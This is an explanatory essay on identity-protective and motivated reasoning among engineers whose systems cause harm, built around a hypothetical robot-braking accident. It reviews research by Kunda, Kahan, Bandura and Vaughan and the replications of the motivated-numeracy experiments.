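# Identity-protective reasoning among technologists whose systems cause harm

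## What identity-protective reasoning is and how it can be told from other explanations

Identity-protective reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that protects one's standing in a group or the group's reputation. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied it mostly in politics, where people on opposite sides interpret the same facts about guns or the climate differently. It may also affect people who build technology. They are often the first to see evidence that a system has hurt someone, they usually understand the system best, and many of them draw part of their self-respect from having built it well. If that self-respect distorts their judgement, a dangerous fault can go unfixed for longer than it should. But builders may doubt a report of harm for other reasons, such as concern for their salaries, their lawyers' advice or good grounds for thinking the report is wrong.

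Suppose an engineer has spent six years on the braking software of a warehouse robot, and one of the robots hits a worker and breaks his wrist. Outside investigators write a report that traces the injury to her software, which started braking too late in their tests. Within an hour of reading it, she has a page of objections. She objects that the investigators ran only twelve tests, that their laboratory floor was smoother than the warehouse floor, and that the worker had stepped over a painted line. All of these are fair to raise, but neither she nor an observer can easily tell whether she would have raised them against a report that cleared her.

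### Motivated reasoning

Psychologists would ask whether the engineer is engaged in motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants, within the limits of what one can justify. The standard account, Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. Kunda argued that people with a directional goal still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and accept it if they find enough. They do not notice that they would have searched differently had they wanted the opposite conclusion, so they keep what Kunda, following earlier writers, called an "illusion of objectivity". If they cannot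 build the case, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

Kunda's 1987 experiment on caffeine shows how researchers try to tell this kind of reasoning from other explanations. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. That difference proves little by itself, because heavy consumers may already have thought caffeine was harmless. But it appeared only among readers who had something to lose. Men, who presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine, didn't show it, and women showed it only when the article described the risk as serious.

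A later experiment by Sherman and Kunda examined the doubts people raise about unwelcome findings. Heavy and light caffeine consumers read a detailed description of a study linking caffeine to the progress of a disease. Those with a reason to dislike the result listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated almost every aspect of it lower, including the sample size and the institution's prestige. They still rated the strong parts of the study above the weak parts. An engineer who concedes the better points of a hostile report may therefore still be biased, because bias can lower their ratings of the strong and weak parts alike.

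Almost any wish can motivate reasoning. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists money, comfort and saving effort alongside the wish to think well of oneself. It treats as unsettled whether the other motives work on their own or only through a person's self-image. A coffee drinker might dismiss bad news about coffee because it spoils her enjoyment, or because being a coffee drinker is part of who she is. Similarly, an engineer who owns shares in her company and dismisses evidence that its systems cause harm may be protecting her money or her self-image.

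### Professional identity

Psychologists use the term social identity for the part of people's self-image that comes from the groups they belong to. Professional identity is the part of social identity that comes from an occupation, field or employer. Information that makes such a group look bad is a social identity threat. The report on the robot threatens the engineer both as the author of the software and as a member of the company. A colleague who never worked on the braking code faces only the threat to the group, so if he also finds the report unconvincing, he cannot be doing so to protect his own record.

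The term comes from the law professor Dan Kahan, who in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (2013) described "identity-protective cognition" as motivated reasoning in defence of one's standing in a group with shared values. In Kahan's account, a citizen who is wrong about climate change does no measurable damage, because her vote and purchases alone change nothing, but if she disagrees with her friends about it, they may think her untrustworthy or stupid. Identity-protective cognition persists because reasoning her way to the group's view can be in her interest. Kahan predicted that people who are good at reasoning would be better at this, and his experiments with American adults supported the prediction.

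This account applies to engineers only in part. The robot engineer has some power over the outcome. If she is wrong about the brakes, more people will get hurt, and she may have to answer for it. Her profession also honours people who find faults, so an engineer who thinks of herself above all as careful might protect that identity by accepting the report too quickly. Professional identity can therefore bias her towards accepting or rejecting the report, depending on which group's opinion she cares about. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) gives a reason to expect that the employer's opinion will often matter most. Engineers specialise, which makes it hard for them to change employers, so their identity and loyalty attach to the organisation they work for.

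Researchers use the term in-group defence for protecting one's group in public, for instance by attacking its critics or shifting blame outside it. The engineer might do this while privately convinced that the investigators are right.

### Moral disengagement

Even if she accepts that the software played a part, she may find ways not to blame herself. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, by the psychologist Albert Bandura (2002), starts from the idea that people keep their conduct in line with their standards by reproaching themselves when they fall short. Bandura uses the term "moral disengagement" for the justifications that stop this self-reproach and let people with ordinary standards do harm without feeling bad about it. He describes eight, and each has a counterpart in the warehouse.

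| Mechanism | What the robot engineer might tell herself |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | These robots save workers' backs. Slowing them down would hurt more people. |
| Euphemistic labelling | It was an unplanned contact event. |
| Advantageous comparison | Forklifts injure far more people than we do. |
| Displacement of responsibility | Management chose the top speed. I built to the specification. |
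| Diffusion of responsibility | Forty of us worked on this, and nobody's piece was unsafe. |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | A wrist heals, and twelve tests prove nothing. |
| Dehumanisation | He is one data point in two million operating hours. |
| Attribution of blame | He stepped over the line. |

Many of Bandura's cases are extreme, including massacres, executions and an arms dealer who supplied Idi Amin, but some come from industry. Bandura noted that the nuclear power industry had called an explosion an "energetic disassembly". Tobacco companies disputed for years that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer, while chemists, advertisers and legislators each did a small part of the work of selling tobacco. *Moral Disengagement*, a teaching page from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, gives a manufacturer's version of the comparison, "My product kills people, but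 not as many as cigarettes do."

Only the sixth mechanism in the table, disregarding or distorting the consequences, directly concerns whether harm occurred. The others mostly accept the harm and address whose fault it was or how bad it looks. A person can therefore be accurate about the evidence and morally disengaged, or the reverse. Bandura's list is also limited as a diagnostic tool, because any excuse in the table might be true, and its wording won't show whether it is. Sometimes the worker did cause the accident. In other cases people blame the nearest human because he is convenient. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails.

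### A worked example

A numerical example makes it clearer what bias would be. Before the report arrives, the engineer has seen six years of good test results and so thinks there is a 20% chance that the braking software has a design fault. An outsider who knows nothing about the software puts the chance at 50%.

How far the report should move them depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that investigators like these blame the software four times as often when it is faulty as when it is sound. The ratio is then 4. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply with odds:

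prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The engineer's 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4 gives even odds, or 50%. The outsider starts at even odds and ends at 4 to 1, or 80%. Both have read the same report and weighed it correctly, but they are still thirty points apart. So a builder and a critic who disagree after an accident may both be reasoning well.

Now suppose the engineer gives the report a ratio of only 1.5. Her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and she ends at 27%. She may distrust all short investigations. To find out, we would have to know how she would have treated an equally good report that cleared the software, for which the proper ratio is 1/4. If she were merely cautious, she would have discounted that report too, using a ratio of 1/1.5, and dropped only to 14%. If she would instead have given it full weight and dropped to 6%, her unequal treatment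 of the two reports is the sign of bias.

Small discounts add up over several reports. Three independent reports against the software should take the engineer from 20% to 94%. If she gives each a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, they take her to 46%, and she can go on thinking that the software is probably fine. When the evidence is mixed, discounting can make her more confident in the software. One report against it and one in favour should cancel out and leave her at 20%, but if she discounts only the first, she ends at 9%. Lord, Ross and Lepper found a similar pattern in a 1979 experiment that Kunda recounts. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. Both groups criticised the methods of the unwelcome study more, and their views ended up further apart.

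### When doubt is reasonable

An observer sees the engineer call the investigation sloppy but can't see the likelihood ratio behind that judgment. A confident person can have good reason to call an investigation sloppy when its result is surprising.

The same example shows why. Suppose a sound investigation always gets the right answer, a botched one is no better than a coin toss, and six investigations in ten are sound. Investigators will then blame a faulty system 80% of the time and a good system 20% of the time, which gives the ratio of 4 again. The engineer thinks a fault unlikely. If investigators blame her software, she should infer that they probably botched the investigation, because the chance that it was sound falls from 60% to about 38%. If they clear the software, she should raise that chance to 71%. The outsider, who had no opinion about the software, stays at 60% in both cases.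 An honest engineer will therefore think worse of the methods behind an unwelcome report.

She will move to 50%, as before. The ratio of 4 already includes her general suspicion that the investigation was botched, so she cannot use that suspicion again to lower the ratio to 1.5. She needs a specific reason, such as knowing that the robot's clock runs slow and that the investigators relied on its timestamps. Builders often know such things, so asymmetry alone does not settle whether someone is biased, and experiments that measure bias by asking people to rate a study's methods are open to challenge. Kunda granted that most of the early experiments had this weakness, but replied that the few researchers who had tried to rule out prior beliefs as the explanation obtained similar results.

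According to Hutmacher and colleagues, some writers think it rational to look harder for flaws in evidence that contradicts a well-founded outlook, while others hold that one should judge a study's methods without regard to its result. On the first view, the engineer may rely on her 20% figure if it rests on six years of tests, but not if it rests on pride, because relying on it would then repeat the original mistake. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, argued that a person protecting an identity looks just like someone with confirmation bias, the tendency to judge new evidence by its fit with what one already believes. The two look alike because her identity shapes both the opinion she starts with and the weight she gives to new evidence.

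Researchers have made some progress in separating the effects of wishes and beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, which Hutmacher and colleagues describe, participants first stated whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study, with only some of them knowing its result. Both their beliefs and their wishes biased their judgements. A critic can still object that people may believe a policy works because they support it, or the reverse. Outside the laboratory, no one asks engineers before an accident how likely they think it is.

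### Rival explanations

Identity is also only one of several things that could make a builder dismiss a report of harm.

Financial interest is the most obvious alternative explanation. The engineer may have shares, a bonus or a job that depends on the robot. She may know that the report is right and keep quiet, which is a fault in her conduct rather than her reasoning. Or the money may give her a directional goal, so that she sincerely comes to doubt the report. This second case is motivated reasoning, but not necessarily identity-protective. Surveys of experts can reveal affiliation bias, a difference in risk judgements that follows who employs the experts, but they often cannot separate financial motives from identity-protective ones, because an employer provides both a salary and an identity.

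Denials made out of legal caution are weak evidence of what people believe. A lawyer may tell the company to admit nothing while a lawsuit is possible and tell the engineer to put nothing in writing. The engineer's silence then looks the same whether she accepts the report or rejects it. Caution can also limit what people find out. Bandura observed that people in authority avoid asking questions whose answers would incriminate them, and quoted a US Secretary of State's instruction to an adviser during the Iran affair: "Just tell me what I need to know".

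The structural explanation is that people see the harm but lack the authority, information or incentives to act on it. Researchers who interview developers often hear versions of this. The engineer may fully agree with the report but have no power to recall a robot, and her inaction could look like denial from outside.

The best-known study of how competent people come to accept a danger concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings, meant to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets, had failed in the cold. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.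 A presidential commission said that NASA managers had broken rules to keep to a schedule.

Vaughan expected to write about misconduct, but after studying NASA's records she concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". Several of the supposed violations had followed NASA's own procedures. For years shuttles had come back with damaged O-rings. Each time, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk, and each safe return made the next decision easier. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as ordinary because nothing has gone badly wrong yet. The engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves prepared the earlier assessments. Warnings also lost detail as they moved up the organisation. Thick packages of charts and a day of argument at the lowest level of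 review became two pages and ten minutes at the top. One engineer who later wished he had done more to stop the launch gave investigators a structural reason for not doing so, saying, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything".

In 2003 seven more people died after a piece of foam insulation struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia. A few days later the programme's manager held up a similar piece and discounted the foam as the probable cause. He said, "We were comfortable with it," which Vaughan thought a predecessor might have said about the O-rings.

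Vaughan's explanation doesn't require anyone to have wanted the shuttle to be safe more than they wanted the truth. A newcomer with no pride in the boosters might have drawn the same conclusion from the same run of damaged seals and safe landings. But Vaughan did not measure what the engineers wished for, and her explanation allows for identity to play a role. She found that managers and engineers shared a professional outlook in which trading safety against cost and schedule was normal. Such an outlook shapes how people in a trade judge any system, including a competitor's, whereas identity protection should make them more lenient toward their own systems.

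Last, the engineer may have reasoned well and still be wrong. If a competent report clears her software and she correctly puts the chance of a fault at 6%, the software will still be faulty in about one such case out of seventeen. Someone who looks only at accidents will see that case and miss the other sixteen.

### Four questions to ask of each case

These explanations overlap, and several can be true of the same person. But they predict different things, and four questions help to tell them apart.

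Telling identity-protective reasoning from honest error depends partly on how strong the evidence was when it arrived. People who know the outcome tend to find the warnings clear, which makes honest error look like denial. The Challenger records show how much can depend on reading the original documents. The commission reported that a NASA technician, Leon Ray, had called the booster design "unacceptable" in a 1977 memo. Vaughan found the memo and saw that Ray had written that making "no change" to the design was unacceptable, and had listed options that would fix it. In a 1985 memo, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe". The word was a formal category at NASA, and more than 700 shuttle parts carried the same rating, so the warning was less desperate than it sounds.

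One sign of identity-protective reasoning is that people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. The robot engineer objected that a sample of twelve tests was too small. If her own team approved the brakes after ten, her objection is evidence of such reasoning. The comparison requires welcome and unwelcome evidence of similar quality, and it must allow for anything she knew about the machine that the investigators did not.

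Unlike legal caution and in-group defence, which affect what people say, identity-protective reasoning affects what they think, so it should also show up in private messages, sworn testimony and decisions about their own safety. If a company disputes a finding in public while its engineers quietly rewrite the code, the people there have probably understood the finding. Confidential reporting is useful here because staff report errors to a body that hides their names and does not punish them, which removes some of their reasons for saying less than they believe.

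Another test is whether people with the same incentives but weaker identification judged differently. This is the closest that a real case comes to Kunda's caffeine experiment, in which the men shared the women's presumed beliefs but not the threat. In the robot case, the comparison would be with someone who has the same shares and legal exposure but does not think of the braking software as hers, perhaps an engineer who joined the team a month before the accident. If she finds the report convincing, financial and legal incentives cannot easily explain the difference. But such people are scarce, and a new engineer also knows less about the brakes, which could explain the difference too.

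## Experiments with numerate citizens, judges, parapsychology researchers and gamers

Experimenters can isolate the effect of people's wishes more easily than observers of a real accident can, because they can show everyone the same evidence and change only whether its conclusion suits them. They can also test whether ability matters. Engineers are good with numbers and have trained for years to judge evidence, which might protect them from identity-protective reasoning or might make them better at finding fault with reports they dislike. Researchers have studied these questions in members of the public, judges, parapsychologists and video gamers. None of these experiments asked people to judge harm done by something they had built, so none closely matches the robot engineer's situation.

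### A table about skin cream

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked why Americans still disagree about subjects such as gun control and nuclear waste when good evidence is available. If the reason is that many people cannot follow the evidence, those who can should disagree less. Kahan favours the explanation that people are protecting their identities, in which case those who can follow the evidence may just defend their side more skilfully.

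In the spring of 2013, the polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults for the experiment. They first took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability to handle quantitative information and the habit of doing so, and scored 3.7 on average. Each person then read about a study and interpreted its results. In one version, medical researchers had tested a new cream on patients with a skin rash.

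| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't.

Most people answer questions like this with a short cut. Some look only at the first row, see that 223 is much more than 75, and conclude that the cream works, ignoring how often patients recovered without it. Others look down the first column and see that 223 is more than 107, ignoring that more than twice as many patients used the cream as went without. The right method is to compare rates, as Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) do in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 (74.8%) got better, compared with 107 (83.6%) of the 128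 who did not, so patients did worse with the cream. Kahan and colleagues had picked the numbers so that both short cuts would give the wrong answer.

Another group of participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that 223 of the treated patients had got worse. In this version the cream helped, since 25.2% of the treated patients had recovered, compared with 16.4% of the others, but the shortcuts made it look harmful.

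Across the whole experiment, 59% of participants got the problem wrong. On the skin-cream versions, even the more numerate half of the sample answered correctly only 48% of the time, and only people with numeracy scores in the top tenth reached 75%. Liberals and conservatives with the same numeracy did about equally well on these versions.

### The same numbers about guns

The remaining participants saw the same four numbers as data about cities. The first row showed cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the second row showed cities that had not. The columns gave the number of cities where crime had fallen and the number where it had risen.

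Suppose that crime fell in 223 of the cities with a ban and rose in 75. Someone using either short cut would conclude that the ban worked, but the rates show that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban than in cities without one. A liberal who favours gun control welcomes the wrong answer and may stop there. A conservative finds it unwelcome, so she has a reason to look again and will find the mistake if she is numerate enough. When the headings are swapped, the liberal has a reason to look again.

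The results fitted this account. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who answered three numeracy questions correctly with people who answered seven correctly. Among the less numerate, people whose side the data supported were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than people whose side the data contradicted. Among the more numerate, the gap was 45 points, so the people better able to read the table disagreed more about what it showed. Numeracy helped mainly when the data supported a person's side. In those cases, it raised the success rate of conservatives by 21 points and of liberals by 32 points. When the data contradicted their side, the increases were 3 and 11 points, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

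Even when the right answer suited their side, the more numerate participants did better than the less numerate, so participants were not simply choosing their side's answer without looking at the table.

This result would be worrying for engineers. It suggests that the robot engineer would redo the arithmetic in a report that blamed her software but accept the arithmetic in a report that cleared the software, and that a more talented engineer would do so more consistently. But the finding was less secure than its later fame suggests. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could have been as low as 4. Surprisingly, people of all political views also did better, by about 26 points, when the right answer was that a ban increases crime. Kahan and colleagues suggested that many participants, whatever their politics, expected a ban to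 fail. If so, that expectation moved answers about as much as partisanship moved those of the less numerate.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Researchers have used the name "motivated numeracy" for two findings. The first is that people misread a table more often when the right answer counts against their side. The second is that numerate people show this bias more strongly. Later experiments have supported the first finding much better than the second.

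Connor and colleagues list four early, successful repeats of the original experiment. Kahan and Peters repeated it with 1,596 people, and Washburn and Skitka extended it to health care, nuclear power and same-sex marriage with 1,347. Khanna and Sood ran three studies on gun laws, and Nurse and Grant tested 504 Australians on climate change. Connor and colleagues then ran their own version on immigration policy with 746 participants, most of them British. They found the bias, but no evidence that it was larger among more numerate participants. Their study was a weak test of that difference because they ran out of money before reaching the planned 1,600 participants. They had also asked everyone to research the topic online first, and a website that some participants used had technical faults.

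Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, had already found the same general bias and no extra bias among numerate people. Members of the original team replied to such failures to find the effect that small convenience samples could not settle the matter, because the effect should appear in a large group of typical Americans.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed an experiment to meet that objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population, and one of the original authors agreed that it was representative enough. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan in advance. Participants saw the original numbers presented as data about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

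People were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate, and numeracy helped them just as much when the right answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half even showed more bias than the more numerate half (19 points versus 2), although the difference could have been chance.

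Stagnaro and colleagues also measured what participants already believed about each policy. These prior beliefs had their own effect of about 6 points, but controlling for them reduced the effect of politics only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior beliefs therefore explain only a little of participants' bias towards their own side. This result helps separate wishes from beliefs, which was the main difficulty with the early experiments on motivated reasoning.

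Stagnaro and colleagues reviewed other attempts to find extra bias among numerate people and counted one independent success (the Australian study), six failures and three mixed results. They left out Washburn and Skitka and Khanna and Sood, so the record is somewhat less one-sided than it appears from their count. They classed *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) as mixed, and a 2022 study by Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina on the effect of incentives during the COVID-19 pandemic as a failure. Incentives matter when applying these findings to engineers, since a survey participant, unlike an engineer, loses nothing by misreading a table.

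Even the general bias does not always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them, although their parties were then arguing over these subjects.

More recent studies found similar results on ability. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) found that more numerate people treated two fictitious studies more evenly, but its test of whether numeracy changed their bias towards their own side was inconclusive. *Mind over bias* (2025) collected nearly 5,000 ratings of news messages from 504 people in the United Kingdom. Participants favoured messages that suited them on both political and non-political topics. Any link between this bias and cognitive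 reflection, the habit of checking one's first answer, was probably small. On political topics, greater reflection was more likely to be linked to less bias than to more.

These replications leave little reason, despite Kahan's own results, to expect the most able engineers to be the most biased. There is also little reason to think ability removes the bias. In Stagnaro and colleagues' data, numerate people made fewer mistakes overall, but across the five topics the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was as wide for them as for everyone else.

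### Where the motivation enters

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, doubt that extra bias among the numerate, even if real, would be evidence of motivated reasoning. They reconstructed Kahan's proposed mechanism and concluded that, although it includes plenty of motivation to reason, it doesn't meet his own definition of motivated reasoning.

The gun table shows how a person's wishes could determine how much work she does without distorting how she weighs the evidence. In Kahan's account, a numerate liberal who likes the answer from the short cut stops there. If she dislikes it, she calculates the two percentages correctly and accepts the result.

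Whether this counts as motivated reasoning depends partly on the definition, since Kunda's account includes searching selectively for facts and rules. The practical result can also be the same. If the robot engineer checks only the reports that blame her software, she will catch their errors, miss those in the reports that clear it, and end up too confident. However, the distinction affects what might help her, because someone who refuses to accept a clear result needs a different remedy from someone who never worked it out.

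Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tested whether helping people with the calculations would reduce the bias. Their tables concerned the effect of Muslim prayer rooms on support for Islamic extremism in German towns. In the first experiment, 974 people in the United Kingdom read a table and then saw it again with instructions for calculating the rates. The instructions reduced the bias only slightly. In the second experiment, the researchers printed the percentages in the table, and the bias fell substantially. This would be expected if people had mostly been avoiding the effort. But Gustafsson and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Baker and others made the numbers more lopsided and left the calculation to the reader. People solved these easier tables more often, but their bias shrank only a little.

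Engineers can calculate percentages, so a table like this would not give them much trouble. The evidence after an accident is usually harder to interpret, because there are only a few tests, the logs are disputed and people disagree about the right comparison. Nobody can give the engineer the answer, and working it out may be the engineer's own job. Engineers could therefore still apply unequal effort to these harder problems, although these experiments did not test that.

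### Judges and lawyers

Numeracy is a general skill, but engineers also have professional training, which teaches people what to look for in a particular kind of problem. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) studied whether such training protects people from identity-protective reasoning. Their participants were 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

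All participants worked on two problems about applying an ambiguous statute. The researchers varied details that should not have affected the legal answer. In one problem, about littering, the conduct had helped either illegal immigrants or workers building a border fence. In the other, about disclosing information, a family counselling clinic was either pro-choice or pro-life. The researchers also measured participants' cultural values, such as how far they favoured hierarchy or equality.

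Members of the public read the law in ways that matched their values, and law students showed only modestly less bias. Judges and lawyers with different values largely agreed with each other about the law. But when the researchers asked about the risks of climate change or of legalising marijuana, the judges divided along the same cultural lines as everyone else.

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues explain this by what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". Training and experience direct a judge's attention to the legally relevant features of a case, and the politically provocative details lose their influence. On this view, the protection comes more from perception than from effort, and it works only on the kind of problem the person has learned to recognise. The law students' results suggest that situation sense takes more than a few terms of law school to develop. The students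 may also have differed from practising lawyers in other ways, since the study compared different people at one time rather than following the same people through their careers.

If the robot engineer's expertise in braking software works like the judges' expertise in statutes, she would read the timing data accurately, whatever she wished it to show. But the details in the legal problems threatened only the judges' cultural identities, and their professional pride, if anything, favoured impartiality. The report on the robot threatens the engineer's professional identity. A closer test would have asked the judges to weigh evidence that their own rulings had sent innocent people to prison.

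The study also measured bias as disagreement between people with different values, so it could not have detected a bias that all judges share. This limits how far its results apply to engineers at one company, who may have different politics but the same reasons for wanting the product to be safe.

Evidence of harm often comes from outside the builder's field. A software engineer may be expert at reading timing logs but have no training in judging a medical study of injured workers. Judges resisted identity-protective reasoning on legal questions but not on others, and engineers might similarly lose that resistance outside their own field.

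### Parapsychologists and their critics

An older experiment was less reassuring about experts judging work in their own field. Koehler (1993), as Kahan describes it, recruited scientists who were actively defending or discrediting parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as extrasensory perception (ESP). They reviewed the methods of a fictional ESP experiment. Half of them read that it had found evidence for ESP, and half that it had found evidence against. Their ratings of the methods depended strongly on whether the result agreed with their existing position, and this effect was considerably larger among the sceptics.

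These scientists were doing what they had been trained to do, and their ratings still depended on the result. Some of this may have been reasonable, although Koehler's study is usually read as a demonstration of confirmation bias. An honest engineer thinks worse of the methods behind an unwelcome report for the same reason. The effect was stronger among sceptics, but this does not show that they were more defensive. Someone who is certain that ESP does not exist has to conclude that a study which found it went wrong somewhere, whereas a parapsychologist who thinks ESP is merely likely can accept that a sound study might fail to find it.

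In *Scientists & identity-protective cognition?*, a draft posted on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan argues that belief and identity were hard to separate for these scientists. They had spent much of their working lives promoting or attacking parapsychology. Their position on it marked which group they belonged to, so a study that contradicted their position threatened both their opinion and their standing.

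Kahan draws two conjectures from the experiments with judges and parapsychology researchers. The first is that professional judgement protects scientists inside their own field but not outside it. Climate scientists would then divide along political lines over gun control but agree about the climate. The second is that professional judgement fails when a factual claim becomes so central to a field's identity that scientists must accept it to be taken seriously. They would then converge on the claim whether or not it was true.

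He does not choose between them, and says that the few studies of scientists have mixed results. In surveys, politics is more weakly linked to risk judgements among scientists than among the public, but only one of the surveys he cites asked scientists about their own subject. He suggests that a proper test would give scientists evidence that differs only in its results, inside and outside their field, and with and without pressure to affirm a belief that defines their profession.

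Both conjectures may be true of the same person. Suppose that everyone at the robot company believes its robots are safer than forklifts. The company was founded on that claim, and newcomers who doubt it soon leave. The engineer might then be entirely fair about an ordinary bug in the braking code, because good engineers are expected to find bugs, but unfair about injury statistics suggesting that forklifts were safer. On Kahan's second conjecture, her colleagues' agreement would be poor evidence for the claim. An outsider who saw only that the experts agreed couldn't tell whether good evidence had led them to agree.

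### Gamers and research on violent games

The experiments with gamers come closer to the engineer's situation in one respect, because the research that people disliked was about the effects of a technology they cared about. *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* (Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2015) begins with a YouTube video by a prominent researcher on violent video games. By March 2014, 86% of the video's 185 ratings were negative, and 85 of the 97 people who commented had attacked the research or the researcher. The team ran three studies in Germany to test whether such attacks come from people who identify strongly with gamers as a group. They measured identification on a six-point scale with statements such as "I am glad to be a gamer".

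The first study was a reanalysis of a survey of 84 people who regularly played video games. Strongly identified gamers tended to comment online more often if they thought research had shown that violent games cause aggression, while weakly identified gamers tended to comment less often if they thought this. The difference between these two trends explained about 6% of the variation in commenting, but neither trend was statistically reliable on its own. The survey did not record whether the comments were hostile.

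In the second study, which was a proper experiment, researchers used a university mailing list to recruit 655 people who played video games. Each person read two short summaries, one of a study that found that violent games increase aggression and one of a study that found no such effect. They could like or dislike each study and comment for or against it, and they then rated its quality. The researchers varied which methods went with which result, so that neither conclusion had the better methods overall.

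People who identified more strongly with gamers rated the threatening study worse, with a correlation of 0.29, but identification was almost unrelated to ratings of the unthreatening study (−0.04). In the 1,120 comments, strong identifiers also criticised the methods of the threatening study more often, with a correlation of 0.16, but not those of the unthreatening one (−0.05). They were no more likely than others to make other complaints about the threatening study, such as that its authors were incompetent or its conclusions foolish. Identification seems to have led people to look for methodological faults in particular. The robot engineer also came up with faults of this kind within an hour of reading the report.

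These effects are modest. With a correlation of 0.29, identification accounted for about 8% of the variation in ratings. Many participants criticised both studies. Of the 655, 89 wrote only praise for the threatening study and only criticism of the other, while 154 did the reverse.

Strongly identified gamers were also more likely to write that violent games do no harm, whichever study they were commenting on, so some of their criticism may have come from prior belief. Nauroth and colleagues point to their earlier experiment, in which identification predicted gamers' evaluations of such research even after controlling for their beliefs about violent games and how much they played. That supports the role of identity, although some gamers may believe that games are harmless because they are proud to be gamers.

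### Praising the group

The third study tried to change the motive directly. Psychologists have found that people become less defensive about unwelcome information after self-affirmation, meaning a chance to feel good about themselves. Nauroth and colleagues compared this with affirming the group. They gave 459 gamers, again from university mailing lists, an easy word puzzle and then a summary of the threatening study. Afterwards they told one third that they had personally scored above average, told another third that gamers in general scored above average and non-gamers below, and gave the rest no feedback.

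Without feedback, each extra point on the identification scale multiplied the odds of posting only a negative comment by 1.71, so someone who scored 5 would have about five times the odds of someone who scored 2. After praise for gamers, the link with identification disappeared, with a multiplier of 0.82 that was not distinguishable from 1. Personal praise did not weaken the link, but it made negative comments less common among both strong and weak identifiers. The researchers concluded that strong identifiers had posted criticism to restore their group's standing, and no longer needed to once something else had restored it.

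However, praise for the group did not change what gamers thought of the study. Strong identifiers were less likely to post an attack after the praise, but they still rated the study worse and disliked it more often, and those who did comment made the same kinds of points as before. In the terms used here, the praise reduced in-group defence but had no detectable effect on identity-protective reasoning. One possible reason is that participants received the praise after reading the summary, when they may already have made up their minds.

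A company might open a meeting about an accident report by praising its engineers' safety record, hoping they would then take the report seriously. If the engineers responded as the gamers did, the praise would make the meeting calmer but would not change their opinion of the report. Managers could mistake the calm for acceptance.

Gamers are a useful comparison with engineers because the obvious rival explanations for objecting to research mostly do not apply to them. They had no salaries or shares at stake, no lawyers had advised them, and no manager could punish them for agreeing with the research. If identification alone can lead people to look harder for flaws in such research, an engineer's objections need not come from money or legal caution. Nauroth and colleagues do mention that gamers may also be motivated by fear that unwelcome findings will lead to sales bans. Engineers who expect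 regulation have a similar reason to object.

Gamers are a poor substitute for engineers in other ways. They use the product but did not build it, so the research did not accuse them of hurting anyone. A gamer risks nothing by posting a negative comment on a blog, while an engineer who dismisses a sound report may face another accident. Engineers' inside knowledge also makes their objections more likely to be correct. These differences should make engineers more careful than gamers. But the gamers did not identify very strongly with their group, averaging about 2.9 out of 6, and someone who has spent six years on one piece of software may well have a stronger attachment.

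## How toxicologists and AI researchers rate the risks of their own fields

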